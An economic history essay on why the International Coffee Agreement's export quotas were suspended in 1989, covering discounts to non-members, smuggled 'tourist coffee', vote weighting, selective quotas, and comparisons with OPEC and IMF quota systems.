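| Exporters' earnings | $10.4 billion | $8.9 billion | +16.7% |

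Quotas raised the price of coffee in member countries by keeping some of it out of their market. Exporters sold part of that coffee to non-member countries, which lowered the price there.

The averages combine two very different years. In 1982 quotas raised prices above the free-market level by 47.4 percent for members and 11.3 percent for non-members. In 1983 they raised the members' price by only 16.7 percent and lowered the non-members' price by 27.2 percent. The effect on outsiders depends on what exporters do with the coffee they cannot sell to members. If they store most of it, total sales fall and outsiders can pay more too. Herrmann makes the general point in *A welfare analysis of non participation in an export quota scheme* that an importing country outside such a scheme may gain or lose compared with a free market.

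To turn prices into gains and losses, Herrmann measured the change in each importing country's consumer surplus:

**ΔW = ∫ a × p^ε dp, from p₁ to p₀**

- **ΔW** is the country's gain, or its loss if the result is negative.
- **p₁** is the price it paid, and **p₀** is the price without quotas.
- **a × p^ε** is the amount it would import at price p, where ε is its price elasticity of demand and a reflects everything else that affects demand.

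The gain or loss is roughly the price difference multiplied by the average of the two import quantities. Importing members as a group therefore lost roughly $643 a tonne on 3.47 million tonnes, or $2.23 billion a year. Herrmann's own figure is $2.24 billion. Non-members gained about $140 million a year.

He estimated that exporters as a group gained $1.7 billion a year, somewhat more than the $1.5 billion rise in their earnings. To measure each country's gain, he used the change in its export earnings, because supply in most exporting countries barely responded to price in the short run. That measure leaves out the cost of storing the 4.3 million bags a year that quotas kept off the world market, and what those bags might earn later.

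The estimates also depend heavily on the model. Herrmann's free-market price works out at $128 a bag, while Coggins projected $85 for 1984/85. Akiyama and Varangis found that quotas slightly reduced exporters' combined revenue over 1981–85, whereas Herrmann found a substantial increase in 1982 and 1983. Records show that there were two prices, but the 30 and 10 percent effects are one model's results for two years.

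### How a cheap bag came back

The price gap made smuggling profitable. Suppose that in 1983 a Central American exporter that has filled its quota sells a bag to a dealer for about $104, the average price outside the agreement. The export papers name a non-member country as the destination, so the bag does not count against the exporter's quota. The dealer then diverts it to a member country, where coffee sells for about $167 a bag.

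Customs officers in a member country should refuse the coffee unless it carries a valid certificate of origin. Article 43 also required a certificate for coffee re-exported from one member to another, to show that it had entered the first country legally. The dealer needs forged or misused papers, or a customs office that does not check carefully. If the dealer succeeds, it makes $63 before freight and other costs. Without those costs, it would break even if customs seized three of every eight bags.

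Traders called this "tourist coffee". Harris (2011), in *Information Central*, cites Marcelo Raffaelli, a former Brazilian delegate to the coffee organization, who blamed middlemen, roasters in importing countries, and exporters trying to evade their quotas. Raffaelli concluded that exporters could not enforce the agreement without the importing countries' help. But some roasters in those countries profited from the fraud and so had a reason not to ask where their coffee came from.

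Pieterse and Silvis mention estimates of three million bags of tourist coffee, more than a quarter of all sales to non-members in 1984/85. The trade was illegal, so nobody could measure it precisely, but if the figure is about right, smuggled coffee equaled about five percent of the global quota. To keep prices in the target range, the Council would have had to allow roughly that much less legal coffee, so exporters that obeyed the rules bore part of the cost.

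### Sales that brought no votes

Under the 1983 formula, sales to non-members earned an exporter no votes, however large they were. Suppose that 800 votes are divided in proportion to exports, and that all exporters together ship 50 million bags a year to members. Two of them export the same total for four years but sell to different customers:

| | Exporter A | Exporter B |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to members | 4.5 million bags | 3 million bags |
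| Exports to non-members | 0.5 million bags | 2 million bags |
| Total exports | 5 million bags | 5 million bags |
| Votes, excluding basic votes | 72 | 48 |

If B finds outside buyers for another million bags a year, it becomes the larger exporter but still has 48 votes. To match A's votes, it would have to sell members 1.5 million more bags in place of other exporters' coffee, which requires a larger quota while quotas apply. With 24 fewer votes than A, B does pay less toward the organization's budget, by 1.2 percent of the total.

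Indonesia was in B's position. If it filled its quota in 1984/85, it shipped about 2.7 million bags to members and almost as many to non-members. Its share was then about 4.6 percent of exports to members but 7.6 percent of all exports. If those proportions had lasted four years, the formula would have given Indonesia about 38 of the 821 votes then allocated according to exports. Counting all exports would have given it about 62.

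The rule therefore held down the votes of several countries that most wanted a new division of quotas. Other Milds producers made 43 percent of all sales to non-members in 1984/85, but those sales did not add to their votes. Exporters whose production had outgrown their quotas could use such sales to show that they had coffee to sell and customers for it, but the same sales to members would also have brought them votes. Indonesia's extra 24 votes would not have changed much in a Council where it took 334 to block a decision, but the rule tended to protect the existing distribution of votes.

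Sales to nonmembers are weak evidence of how much governments valued votes. Most of this coffee could not legally have been sold to members, so exporters were not choosing between a sale that earned votes and one that didn't. When exporters did have a choice, members usually paid more, so a government interested only in money would also have filled its quota first.

When an importing country that had not belonged to the previous agreement joined, Article 32 required the Council to adjust basic quotas, taking account of which exporters had supplied that country between 1976 and 1982. Exports to the new member would then count towards votes, although the article on votes does not specify whether earlier shipments counted too. Exporters that sold a lot to non-members therefore had some reason to want those customers to join, but customers who bought at a discount had little reason to do so.

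### Why importing members objected

Importing members complained that they were subsidizing coffee drinkers elsewhere, including in the Eastern Bloc. Wallis, the State Department official, put the benefit to the Eastern Bloc at about $110 million a year. Spread over 4.3 million bags, that is about 19 cents a pound, well below the 47-cent price gap of 1983, so his estimate was not unreasonably high.

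Still, only about a quarter of the gap was a subsidy to outsiders. On Herrmann's averages, members paid $862 a tonne more than non-members. Quotas raised the members' price by $643 above the free-market price and lowered the outside price by $218 below it. If exporters had stopped giving discounts but kept the quotas, members would still have paid well above the free-market price. Their anger at the discounts was partly anger at the cost of the agreement itself, which was easier to see when other countries were buying the same coffee for less.

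The quality of the coffee made the discounts harder for members to accept. In a July 1989 bulletin quoted by Harris, the German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos complained that members saw the fine coffee they wanted "passing by on its way to the non-members". This was a trading firm's view, but the problem with country quotas was real, because a country could have more high-quality coffee than its quota allowed while buyers in member countries wanted more of it.

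The American representative also accused exporters of delaying shipments to members to offer deals to outsiders. The annual figures do little to support this accusation. Exporters shipped their full quota in 1982/83 and 57.5 million bags of a 58.2 million quota in 1984/85. Delays within the year or shortages of particular types could still have caused trouble. Pieterse and Silvis also report the opposing view that importers had little to complain about, because exporters were supplying what they needed.

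An importer could in principle leave the agreement and buy at the outside price. Herrmann calculated what each importing member would gain or lose by leaving, assuming the organization kept the members' price on target. Twelve small importers would have been better off outside, because they could buy at the outside price without changing it. Eleven large ones would not, because their demand would have raised the outside price, perhaps even above the members' price. The large importers, which had the most votes to change the agreement, therefore had the least to gain by leaving it.

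### The remedies

In Article 2 of the treaty, exporting members had already promised not to maintain government measures that let coffee be sold to non-members on better commercial terms than to members. But the rule covered only government measures, allowed for "normal trade practices" and set no penalty of its own.

In April 1985 the Executive Board adopted a stricter rule, Resolution 336, which required exporters to charge non-members at least what members paid for coffee of comparable quality. Pieterse and Silvis report that the price gap narrowed at first. Less than a year after the rule was adopted, in February 1986, the Council suspended quotas, which removed the gap. By then drought in Brazil had also raised prices, so it is hard to tell how much the resolution achieved.

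Exporters as a group could have gained from charging non-members the same price as members. Herrmann's import figures imply that a ten percent price rise would cut non-members' purchases by only about 1.4 percent. If so, raising the 1983 outside price by 60 percent, to the members' level, would have reduced purchases by about six percent. But any exporter could win customers from the others by secretly undercutting them. The resolution set a minimum price without deciding who would supply the outside market, so exporters had the same temptation to cheat that had weakened their pacts in the 1950s.

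Another possible remedy was the treaty's stock rule, which Brazil had resisted. If members had applied it, an exporter that sold a bag to a nonmember would have had less coffee in stock and so a smaller quota the next year. With a variable quota of 16.8 million bags and, say, 50 million bags of verified stocks, each bag kept in storage would bring about a third of a bag of extra quota. At the average prices of 1982 and 1983, the right to sell that third of a bag to members instead of nonmembers was worth about $17. Holding a $115 bag for a year at ten percent interest would cost $11.50, before warehouse charges. The rule might have discouraged some sales, but probably not those by countries that lacked storage or urgently needed foreign currency.

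Extending quotas to sales to non-members would have dealt with the oversupply directly. But exporters would then have had to divide a second quota, and those that sold most to non-members could have lost a large part of their trade. Bohman and Jarvis therefore expected many exporters to oppose such proposals, which members were still arguing over in 1989.

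## Selective quotas and the suspension of July 1989

Importing members wanted more of the mild Arabicas that exporters were selling at a discount elsewhere. The quota system was slow to provide them, because the Council normally raised or lowered every larger exporter's quota by the same percentage, whatever type of coffee it grew. For 1988/89 the Council adjusted each coffee group's quotas separately, but the quota system ended before that coffee year was over.

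### Why one percentage did not suit four coffees

American retail sales of gourmet coffee, which uses the better Arabicas, rose from $210 million in 1983 to an estimated $675 million in 1989. Foli reports that they made up more than a tenth of all American coffee sales by then. Roasters needed more mild coffee rather than a larger supply of coffee overall.

Suppose roasters want another million bags of Other Milds when the global quota is 50 million. Producers of Other Milds had 23.56 percent of the basic quotas in 1988/89. If all quotas had to rise by the same percentage, the Council would have to raise them by 8.5 percent to supply the extra million. That would add 4.24 million bags, more than three-quarters of them of other types. If demand has an elasticity of −0.19, that much extra coffee would lower the average price by about a third, so exporters had good reason to refuse.

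The composite indicator price, which triggered adjustments, also obscured the problem because it averaged the prices of Other Milds and Robustas. If Other Milds rise from 130 to 150 cents a pound while Robustas fall from 115 to 95, the average stays at 122.5 cents and no adjustment is triggered, although one coffee has become scarce and the other plentiful. Foli explains that the indicator left out Brazilian and Colombian coffee because official bodies in those countries administered the price quotations, and importers feared those bodies would manipulate them.

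### How selective quotas work

The 1983 treaty allowed a different method (United Nations, 1983). Article 38 let the Council set a price range for each coffee group and targets for the differences between the groups' prices, and Article 39 then let it adjust quotas in response to each group's price. The treaty required a study of whether this was feasible, and a new decision each time the Council set a composite price range. It contained no formula, so members had to negotiate one.

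The example below uses the actual group shares from 1988/89, but the prices and the rule are invented. Under this rule, a group's quota rises by five percent if its price is above its range and falls by five percent if its price is below it.

| Coffee group | Price range (cents a pound) | Current price | Quota before (thousand bags) | Quota after (thousand bags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian Milds | 130–150 | 140 | 9,920 | 9,920 |
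| Other Milds | 125–145 | 150 | 11,780 | 12,369 |
| Brazilian and other natural Arabicas | 115–135 | 125 | 16,595 | 16,595 |
| Robustas | 100–120 | 95 | 11,705 | 11,120 |
| Total | | | 50,000 | 50,004 |

Roasters get 589,000 more bags of Other Milds and the total hardly changes.

A country with a tenth of the Other Milds quota can now ship about 59,000 more bags to members. If it would otherwise have sold them outside the agreement at a 40 percent discount, and prices stay the same, it earns an extra $4.7 million in the first year. If 821 votes are divided in proportion to exports, as in 1984/85, the country also gains about one vote, but only after four full calendar years. Other Milds producers together gain about ten votes, and Robusta producers lose about ten.

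The income is less certain than this suggests, because the extra coffee should lower the price of Other Milds. If the price fell by more than about three cents, the group as a whole would earn less than it had from its old quota and discounted sales. Robusta exporters would lose nothing if the smaller supply raised their price from 95 cents to 100. Both outcomes depend on how readily roasters switch between types.

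Selective quotas moved quota between coffee groups but kept each country's share within its group the same, so they also left the dispute over those shares unresolved. El Salvador, which barely had enough coffee to fill its quota, would receive the same percentage increase as Costa Rica, which had plenty to spare.

Governments' views of selective quotas depended on whose coffee was in demand. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró report that Costa Rica and other Latin American countries opposed selective quotas in the late 1960s. They argued that a higher price for African coffee might reflect the European Community's favorable treatment of African producers rather than stronger demand. Twenty years later Costa Rica helped lead the group that wanted larger quotas for high-quality coffee.

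### What happened in 1988/89

The October 1988 deal set a global quota of 56 million bags and was meant to keep the average price between 115 and 145 cents. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that it was also supposed to make choice grades easier to get, and that delegates called it very complicated.

Colombia's coffee growers' federation, the Federación Nacional de Cafeteros, published the results in late 1989. Its *Informe al XLVI Congreso Nacional de Cafeteros* explains that the Council released more mild coffee according to the price gap between Other Milds and Robustas. The Council gave the Arabica groups almost all of the two million bags of quota it restored, and it cut only Robusta quotas.

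| Coffee group | Share of quota before | Restored if all groups had the same percentage (thousand bags) | Actually restored (thousand bags) | Cut (thousand bags) | Share of quota after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian Milds | 19.84% | 397 | 535 | 0 | 20.55% |
| Other Milds | 23.56% | 471 | 597 | 0 | 24.32% |
| Brazilian and other natural Arabicas | 33.19% | 664 | 824 | 0 | 34.21% |
| Robustas | 23.41% | 468 | 43 | about 1,170 | 20.92% |

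The federation's figures imply that a uniform system would have cut five million bags across all four groups. The two mild groups therefore ended up with about 2.4 million more bags than they would have had. Brazil's group also did well, with about 1.8 million more. (The federation gives 1.5 million, apparently because it subtracted a figure that it should have added.)

The selective system let in about 3.8 million more bags in total than the same adjustments applied uniformly would have, so part of the benefit to importers came from a larger quota rather than a better mix of coffee.

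Other Milds' share of the quota rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point. If the gain had lasted four full years, it would have been worth about six votes to the whole group. Shipments in the last three months of 1988 first counted toward votes in October 1989, and shipments in 1989 did not count until October 1990. There were no quotas left to vote on by either date.

### The positions in the talks

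The 1983 agreement was due to expire at the end of September 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that fears it might collapse contributed to panic selling in July 1988, and that London coffee prices fell to their lowest in seven years.

When formal talks on renewal opened in November 1988, producers wanted minor reforms, while the United States and many European importers wanted radical ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Survival of Coffee Pact at Stake as Talks Begin* quotes a delegate who said the American industry would not accept another five years of non-members buying coffee for 30 to 40 percent less. West Germany and Britain agreed that the two-price market had to end. The European Community was divided, however, because France was willing to accept the existing system if members improved it.

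Several importing countries proposed a universal quota, a single limit covering exports to both members and non-members. Exporters would then have no reason to sell to non-members at a discount, because every bag would count against the quota wherever it was sold. They would send more coffee to members until prices in the two markets were equal.

According to the Federación Nacional de Cafeteros, producers objected to this because they expected more coffee to reach members and lower the price there, and they doubted that anyone could enforce the limit. On the federation's figures, members paid an average of 114 cents a pound in the year to June 1989 and non-members paid 86. If total exports had stayed the same, a single price would have been around 109 cents, saving importing members only about five cents a pound.

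A universal quota would also have reopened the question of how to divide quota shares, which would have favored countries such as Indonesia that sold a lot to non-members and disadvantaged Brazil.

Colombia offered a compromise, which the federation says a large group of producers and consumers supported. It proposed separate quotas for members and non-members, an obligation to hold back the expected surplus, and a gradual transition to a single market. The federation also describes a commercial conflict among importers, in which the United States accused European countries of benefiting from the cheap sales, and American trading houses wanted to break up a business in which their rivals were strong.

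*International Coffee Organization Talks In London* (Neagle, 1989) reported an open clash over the universal quota in February 1989. Another plan had failed by 11 April (Neagle, 1989, *Plan For New International Coffee Organization Quota Arrangement Fails*), and a further round of talks collapsed in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* reported that Brazil and the United States were far apart before the final meeting, mainly over cheap sales to countries outside the agreement.

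Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró describe the two proposals remaining in 1989. Brazil, Colombia and the European Economic Community wanted to extend the agreement and redistribute the quotas. The producers of Other Milds, including the Central American exporters, wanted larger quotas for high-quality coffee before any extension. Colombia had accepted the dissidents' demand in 1986 but now sided with Brazil.

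The two plans differed on timing as well as size. If members extended the agreement first, the dissidents would lose the approaching deadline, their best means of pressure. If members redistributed quotas first, Brazil would have to give up quota without knowing whether the system would survive.

African exporters' positions are less clear. Neither Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró nor the Colombian federation attributes a common position to them, and their interests differed. Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda grew mainly Robusta, so they belonged to the group that bore all of the cuts in 1988/89. Kenya and Ethiopia grew Arabica. The World Bank projections gave both Côte d'Ivoire and Ethiopia reason to want an extension, but Côte d'Ivoire had little reason to want an extension with larger quotas for milds.

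### Why neither plan passed

Neither proposal received enough votes. The accounts do not record how each member voted, but the vote totals in force in June 1986 give a rough idea of what was possible.

Brazil and Colombia together had 394 exporter votes, well above the 334 needed to block a quota decision. The European Community's ten members had 437 importer votes in 1984/85, and Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986. The sponsors of the rival plan could therefore defeat the Other Milds plan with either their exporter votes or their importer votes.

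The plan backed by Brazil, Colombia and the Community had a better chance but could still be blocked. On the exporters' side, nine producers of Other Milds had 215 votes and needed another 119 to block it. On the importers' side, the United States had 268 and needed another 66. Extending the treaty required 70 percent of all votes on each side, so the United States needed only another 33 to block an extension. These totals do not show whether it used this power or exporters stopped the plan first.

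### The Council's decision

On 3 July 1989 the Council adopted Resolution 347. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the resolution suspended quotas from 4 July and extended the 1983 agreement for two years from 1 October, with no quotas and almost none of its other economic provisions.

Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró add that the July 1989 decision also ended the verification of stocks and set rules for certificates of origin when no quotas applied. The certificates recorded where coffee came from but no longer limited how much a country could sell. The organization, the Council, its weighted votes and the members' contributions continued. Exporters still earned votes by shipping coffee to importing members, but the votes no longer gave them any say over export quotas.

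The Council suspended the agreement's quotas, but the agreement itself stayed in force. Brazil and Colombia had both proposed extending it. Some later descriptions of the decision are misleading, including a report by SUNS (1992) that says the pact collapsed when the two countries pulled out.

### How far prices fell

Brazil, Colombia and Mexico put large quantities of coffee on the market. According to Foli, the New York spot price of Brazilian Arabica fell 32 percent in one month, from $1.15 a pound in June 1989 to $0.78 in July. The price averaged about $0.70 from July 1989 to June 1993, 39 percent below its June 1989 level.

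The Federación Nacional de Cafeteros put the average price of all exports at 109 cents in the twelve months to June 1989 and 60 cents in the next twelve, a fall of 45 percent. The federation was writing about five months after the suspension, so more than half of the second year was a forecast.

| | July 1988 to June 1989 | July 1989 to June 1990, partly forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to members (million bags) | 53.4 | 59.0 | +10% |
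| Price to members (cents a pound) | 114 | 61 | −47% |
| Exports to non-members (million bags) | 11.4 | 12.0 | +5% |
| Price to non-members (cents a pound) | 86 | 56 | −35% |
| Exporters' total income | $9.3 billion | $5.6 billion | −40% |

Non-members also paid less, although they had already been buying at a discount. The price gap narrowed from 28 cents to a forecast five.

The federation expected coffee drinkers to receive $1.4 billion of the $3.3 billion that importing members would save, and traders, roasters and shops to keep the other $1.9 billion. This split depends on its assumption that retail prices in those countries would fall by about 18 percent, and the federation had an interest in showing that the suspension helped middlemen.

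It also argued that no producing country had gained in the short run, and the arithmetic supports this for nearly all of them. After a 45 percent price fall, a country has to export 82 percent more coffee to earn the same amount. An exporter that had sold half its coffee to members and half to non-members, at the average prices in the table, would still have needed to export about 71 percent more.

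The dissidents had wanted larger quotas at the old price, and some may have expected a compromise until the end. The federation blamed inexperienced negotiators for underestimating how unstable the market was. It added that the larger producers could compete better than their critics because they had stocks to sell and high export taxes to cut. To compete, Colombia quickly reduced the premium it charged for quality from as much as 15 cents a pound in early 1989 to three cents, and let buyers order up to five months ahead.

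### The attempts to bring quotas back

President Virgilio Barco of Colombia wrote to President George H. W. Bush on 4 September 1989 to propose new talks. According to Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró, the Council concluded in 1990, after several meetings, that there was no basis for renegotiating the agreement.

When negotiations resumed in the early 1990s, importers asked for much more than they had before 1989. According to Foli, American officials insisted on a universal quota and a separate indicator price for each type of coffee. The Independent reported that Myles Frechette, the chief American coffee negotiator, told producers that "the US will not return to the old system". He wanted exporters to do most of the policing. Importers would let undocumented coffee in, and the organization would investigate afterward and punish the country that had exceeded its quota.

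This reversed the original arrangement, in which importers' customs officers turned such coffee away. Britain offered to report undocumented shipments but also wanted tough penalties, which one of its officials said had been notably absent before 1989. The Brazilian negotiator Clodoaldo Hugueney complained that importers kept returning to principles when he wanted to discuss detailed controls, according to The Independent.

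One two-week meeting ended in deadlock without reaching the hardest questions, which The Independent identified as each country's quota and the prices to defend. The newspaper said these issues had led to the collapse of the previous pact.

Producers then tried to limit exports without the importers. The Los Angeles Times' *Latin Americans Try to Raise Coffee Prices* (1993) reported that Brazil, Colombia and the Central American countries agreed in July 1993 to hold back 20 percent of their exports starting in October. Twenty-eight countries from Latin America, Africa and Asia founded the Association of Coffee Producing Countries in September to run the scheme. That month, the United States announced that it was leaving the International Coffee Organization because it did not "have the support at home" to stay.

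Prices rose from less than 70 cents in October 1993 to more than a dollar in May 1994. Brazilian and Colombian officials credited the retention scheme, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) found that most outside experts thought prices would have risen anyway. These experts pointed out that prices kept rising after producers called off the scheme in April.

A new agreement, concluded in London on 30 March 1994, contained no export quotas. Tractatenblad's *International Coffee Agreement 1994* (1994) lists the agreement's purposes as international cooperation, consultation, statistics, studies and the promotion of coffee drinking. The agreement kept separate majorities for exporters and importers, although members no longer had quotas to vote on.

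### What caused the suspension

The evidence is most direct for the dispute over quota shares. Both of the final proposals were about redistribution, and the Colombian federation called the failure to reconcile competing claims the immediate cause of the break. Colombia was a party to the dispute, but its account did not blame a single opponent. British press reports of the later talks also listed country quotas among the issues that ended the pact.

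Discounts to non-members are almost as well documented. Before the suspension, American, West German and British delegates said they would not accept another agreement that allowed these discounts. The two problems were linked, because exporters with small quotas made many of the discounted sales.

The Federación Nacional de Cafeteros disputed part of the importers' complaint. It argued that little coffee could have been smuggled back into member countries, because large-scale smuggling would have closed the price gap. But smuggling was costly and risky, so a steady illegal trade could exist alongside a large gap.

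Changing taste clearly mattered to roasters, but it explains the timing of the suspension less well. The talks failed in a year when selective adjustments had already given members about 2.4 million more bags of mild coffee. The price evidence is mixed. Colombia's large cut in its quality premium after the suspension suggests that quotas had made mild coffee scarce. But *A Brief History of Coffee Price Volatility in the Modern Era* (Daily Coffee News, 2014) reports that the gap between Arabica and Robusta prices widened dramatically in the free market after 1990. If a shortage of milds under quotas had been the main problem, we would expect the gap to have narrowed. Later growth in the supply of Robusta, or a further shift in taste, could explain why it widened.

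Washington's weaker strategic interest better explains why quotas never returned than why they ended. The Berlin Wall fell four months after the suspension, so its fall cannot have caused the decision. American officials were still negotiating for a reformed agreement in 1989, but their domestic support was already shrinking. In February 1988 the National Coffee Association, which represented most American traders and roasters, had backed free trade unless it was assured of an acceptable agreement. A government that still saw coffee as a defense against communism might have overruled the industry. The American statement of 1993 is direct evidence of lost support, but it concerns a decision made four years after the suspension.

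Brazilian policy is the hardest to judge. Brazil had resisted a smaller share throughout the decade, and its large crop of 1987/88 added to the surplus, making it less willing to compromise and failure more damaging for everyone. Yet in 1989 it supported an extension with some redistribution. Without knowing how much quota Brazil offered to give up, we can't tell whether this was a serious concession or a way to avoid blame. Brazil did not have enough votes to block a settlement alone if everyone voted.

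There is no direct evidence that the vote link influenced governments' positions on quotas. None of these accounts of 1988 and 1989 mentions a government that sought quota for the votes it would bring, or refused to give up quota because it would lose votes.

### Would separate votes have saved the quotas?

If Brazil had agreed to give up three percentage points of the quota for members, its share would have fallen by 1.6 million bags a year, based on export figures for 1988/89. Even if it had sold all of those bags to non-members at the lower price, it would have lost about $59 million a year, starting immediately. It would also have lost about 25 votes over more than four years, but Brazil and Colombia would still have had about 369 votes between them, enough to block a quota decision. A rule protecting Brazil's votes would have prevented the loss of votes, which was smaller and came later,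 but not the financial loss.

Giving every exporter the same number of votes would have been a much larger change. With 50 exporting members, each would have had 20 votes, and Brazil and Colombia together could no longer have blocked a plan. The eleven producers of Other Milds identified in the earlier disputes would have had 220 votes, about the same as before. They would still have needed the votes of many Robusta exporters, who had just absorbed all the cuts of 1988/89, to pass a plan that favored milds.

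Neither change would have affected the importers' votes. The European Community could still have rejected the Other Milds plan, and the United States, with a few allies, could still have rejected the rival plan. Separate votes might have made an exporter slightly more willing to trade away quota, but they would probably not have produced a settlement in July 1989.

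## What happens when votes and entitlements are separated

Comparing the coffee agreement with organizations that divided valuable rights under different voting rules gives a rough test of how much linking votes to export quotas added to the quota disputes. In the 1980s the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) set production quotas but gave every member one vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, bases each member's contribution, votes and access to loans on one number. The coffee organization still weights votes by trade, although it no longer limits exports.

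### Oil quotas with one vote per country

OPEC's statute gives each full member one vote and requires unanimity on everything except procedure. A larger quota therefore brought a country more oil income but no more votes. If the link between votes and quotas had caused most of the conflict over coffee quotas, OPEC should have found it easier to divide its own.

It did not, as Iraq's long demand for a quota equal to Iran's shows. The two countries had been at war since 1980. In December 1986, after a collapse in oil prices, OPEC allotted Iran about 2.26 million barrels a day and Iraq 1.47 million. Iraq refused its quota and stayed outside the system for two years, while new pipelines through Turkey and Saudi Arabia let it export more. In November 1988, three months after the ceasefire, OPEC gave both countries the same quota. Its production allocations before and after the deal were:

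| Member | Quota from July 1987 (million barrels a day) | Share | Quota from January 1989 (million barrels a day) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 2.369 | 14.3% | 2.640 | 14.3% |
| Iraq | 1.540 (refused) | 9.3% | 2.640 | 14.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.343 | 26.2% | 4.524 | 24.5% |
| Ten other members | 8.348 | 50.3% | 8.696 | 47.0% |
| Total | 16.600 | 100% | 18.500 | 100% |

Iran kept its share, and the other members gave up the five percentage points that Iraq gained. They could do this without cutting production because the total rose by 11 percent. The coffee compromise of 1980 had also relied on spare quota.

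Iraq's quota rose by 1.1 million barrels a day, an increase worth about $6 billion a year at $15 a barrel. But Iraq was already producing much of that oil outside the quota system, and it had asked for a quota equal to Iran's rather than for a particular volume. Iraq seems to have cared about rank as well as income, even though no votes were at stake.

The comparison with OPEC shows that quota disputes can be bitter even when votes are not tied to quotas. It cannot show how much the link added to the bitterness of disputes over coffee quotas, because OPEC differed in other ways. Two of its members were at war, and its unanimity rule may have made agreement harder than a two-thirds majority rule would have.

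### One number for money, votes and loans

The IMF is a much closer match to the early coffee agreements. According to the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (IMF, 2026), a member's quota determines its mandatory contribution and, together with basic votes, its voting power. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the Fund issues. SDRs are a reserve asset that members can exchange for currency.

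Each IMF member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* that Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes. Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. They raise Ethiopia's share from about 0.06 percent of quotas to 0.09 percent of votes.

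A formula agreed in 2008 guides the quotas:

**c = (0.50 × Y + 0.30 × O + 0.15 × V + 0.05 × R)^0.95**

- **c** is the country's calculated quota share, before the Fund rescales all the results to add up to 100 percent.
- **Y** is its share of world output, measured 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power.
- **O** is its share of international payments and receipts, a measure of openness.
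- **V** is its share of the variability in receipts and capital flows.
- **R** is its share of official reserves.

The exponent of 0.95 slightly favors small economies. It raises the result for a country with 0.1 percent on every measure by about a quarter, relative to a country with ten percent.

The formula alone does not set the quotas. Changing them requires 85 percent of the total voting power and the consent of each member whose quota would change. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it can block a change on its own. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, describes this as an effective veto.

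The sixteenth review, the latest completed, left members' shares unchanged. In December 2023 members with 92.86 percent of the voting power approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota, according to the IMF. Many members would have supported changing the shares at the same time, Context.ph reported, but the governors left this to the seventeenth review and asked the Executive Board for options by June 2025.

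Even the equal increase has not taken effect. The IMF (2025) explains that members with at least 85 percent of quotas must first consent in writing. Participants in the New Arrangements to Borrow, a standing set of credit lines to the Fund, must also agree to reduce those lines. By the end of October 2024, 42 members with 36.65 percent of quotas had consented to the increase, according to the IMF. A year later, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented.

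The United States holds about 17.4 percent of quotas, so the other members cannot reach the 85 percent threshold without it. Its consent would have been enough to pass the threshold on the October 2025 count. On 14 October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still working to secure approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The IMF has extended the deadline for consent several times, most recently to 15 November 2026 (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

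The delay also protects existing shares. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) reports that the seventeenth review cannot conclude until Congress approves the sixteenth. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair Statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) notes that the work on new shares has shrunk from options due by June 2025 to a set of principles due in spring 2026. Ministers endorsed those principles in April 2026, in a statement published by the IMF (2026).

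The principles call for shares that better reflect the world economy, but also for protecting the poorest members and avoiding "excessive change" in any one country's share in a single review. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula is still suitable and have agreed to develop a new one. Bessent wants any new division to reflect that formula. A country that expects to lose share can therefore dispute the formula, then dispute the pace of change, and then delay its consent.

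This does not prove that the United States is stalling to protect its share. Its government says it supports the 50 percent increase, and Congress may have other priorities. Whatever the motive, the result favors countries whose quotas exceed their current weight in the world economy.

Those countries lose little from delay because the old quotas stay in force until new ones replace them, whereas a coffee exporter that blocked new basic quotas could lose the higher price as well. This difference helps explain how the Fund has kept working for years with disputed shares.

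The IMF also offers better evidence than the coffee agreement that votes can be worth pursuing in themselves. A rich country or one with large reserves is unlikely to borrow from the Fund, and a larger quota obliges it to contribute more. If such a country still wants a larger share, as China does, it is more plausibly seeking influence over the Fund's lending, and the standing that comes with it, than access to loans.

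IMF members have, however, also provided money through loans, which carry no votes. When the IMF announced the 2023 quota increase, it had SDR 364 billion available from the New Arrangements to Borrow and SDR 141 billion from bilateral loans, together more than the SDR 476 billion in quotas. Lending let governments strengthen the Fund without settling who should control it, but it gave the lenders no formal influence.

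### Coffee votes without export quotas

The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) shows that exporting members' votes still depend partly on their exports. The 42 exporting members have five basic votes each, or 210 in total, and the other 790 are divided in proportion to average exports from 2021 to 2024. Exports to non-members now count too.

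Vietnam had 10.59 percent of these exports. That share of 790 is 83.7, which rounds to 84, and its basic votes bring the total to 89. (Rounding across all exporters leaves two of the 1,000 votes unassigned.)

| Exporter | Share of exports | Proportional votes | Total votes | Total after removing members in arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 40.53% | 320 | 325 | 358 |
| Colombia | 11.20% | 89 | 94 | 103 |
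| Vietnam | 10.59% | 84 | 89 | 97 |
| Indonesia | 6.59% | 52 | 57 | 62 |
| Tanzania | 0.89% | 7 | 12 | 0 |

Vietnam's votes give it a say in the organization's budget and work, but no export quota. They also determine its contribution, which is 4.46 percent of the members' total. If its share of exports rose by one percentage point, it would gain about eight votes and pay another 0.4 percent of the budget. In the quota years, an additional percentage point of basic quota could be worth tens of millions of dollars a year to an exporter.

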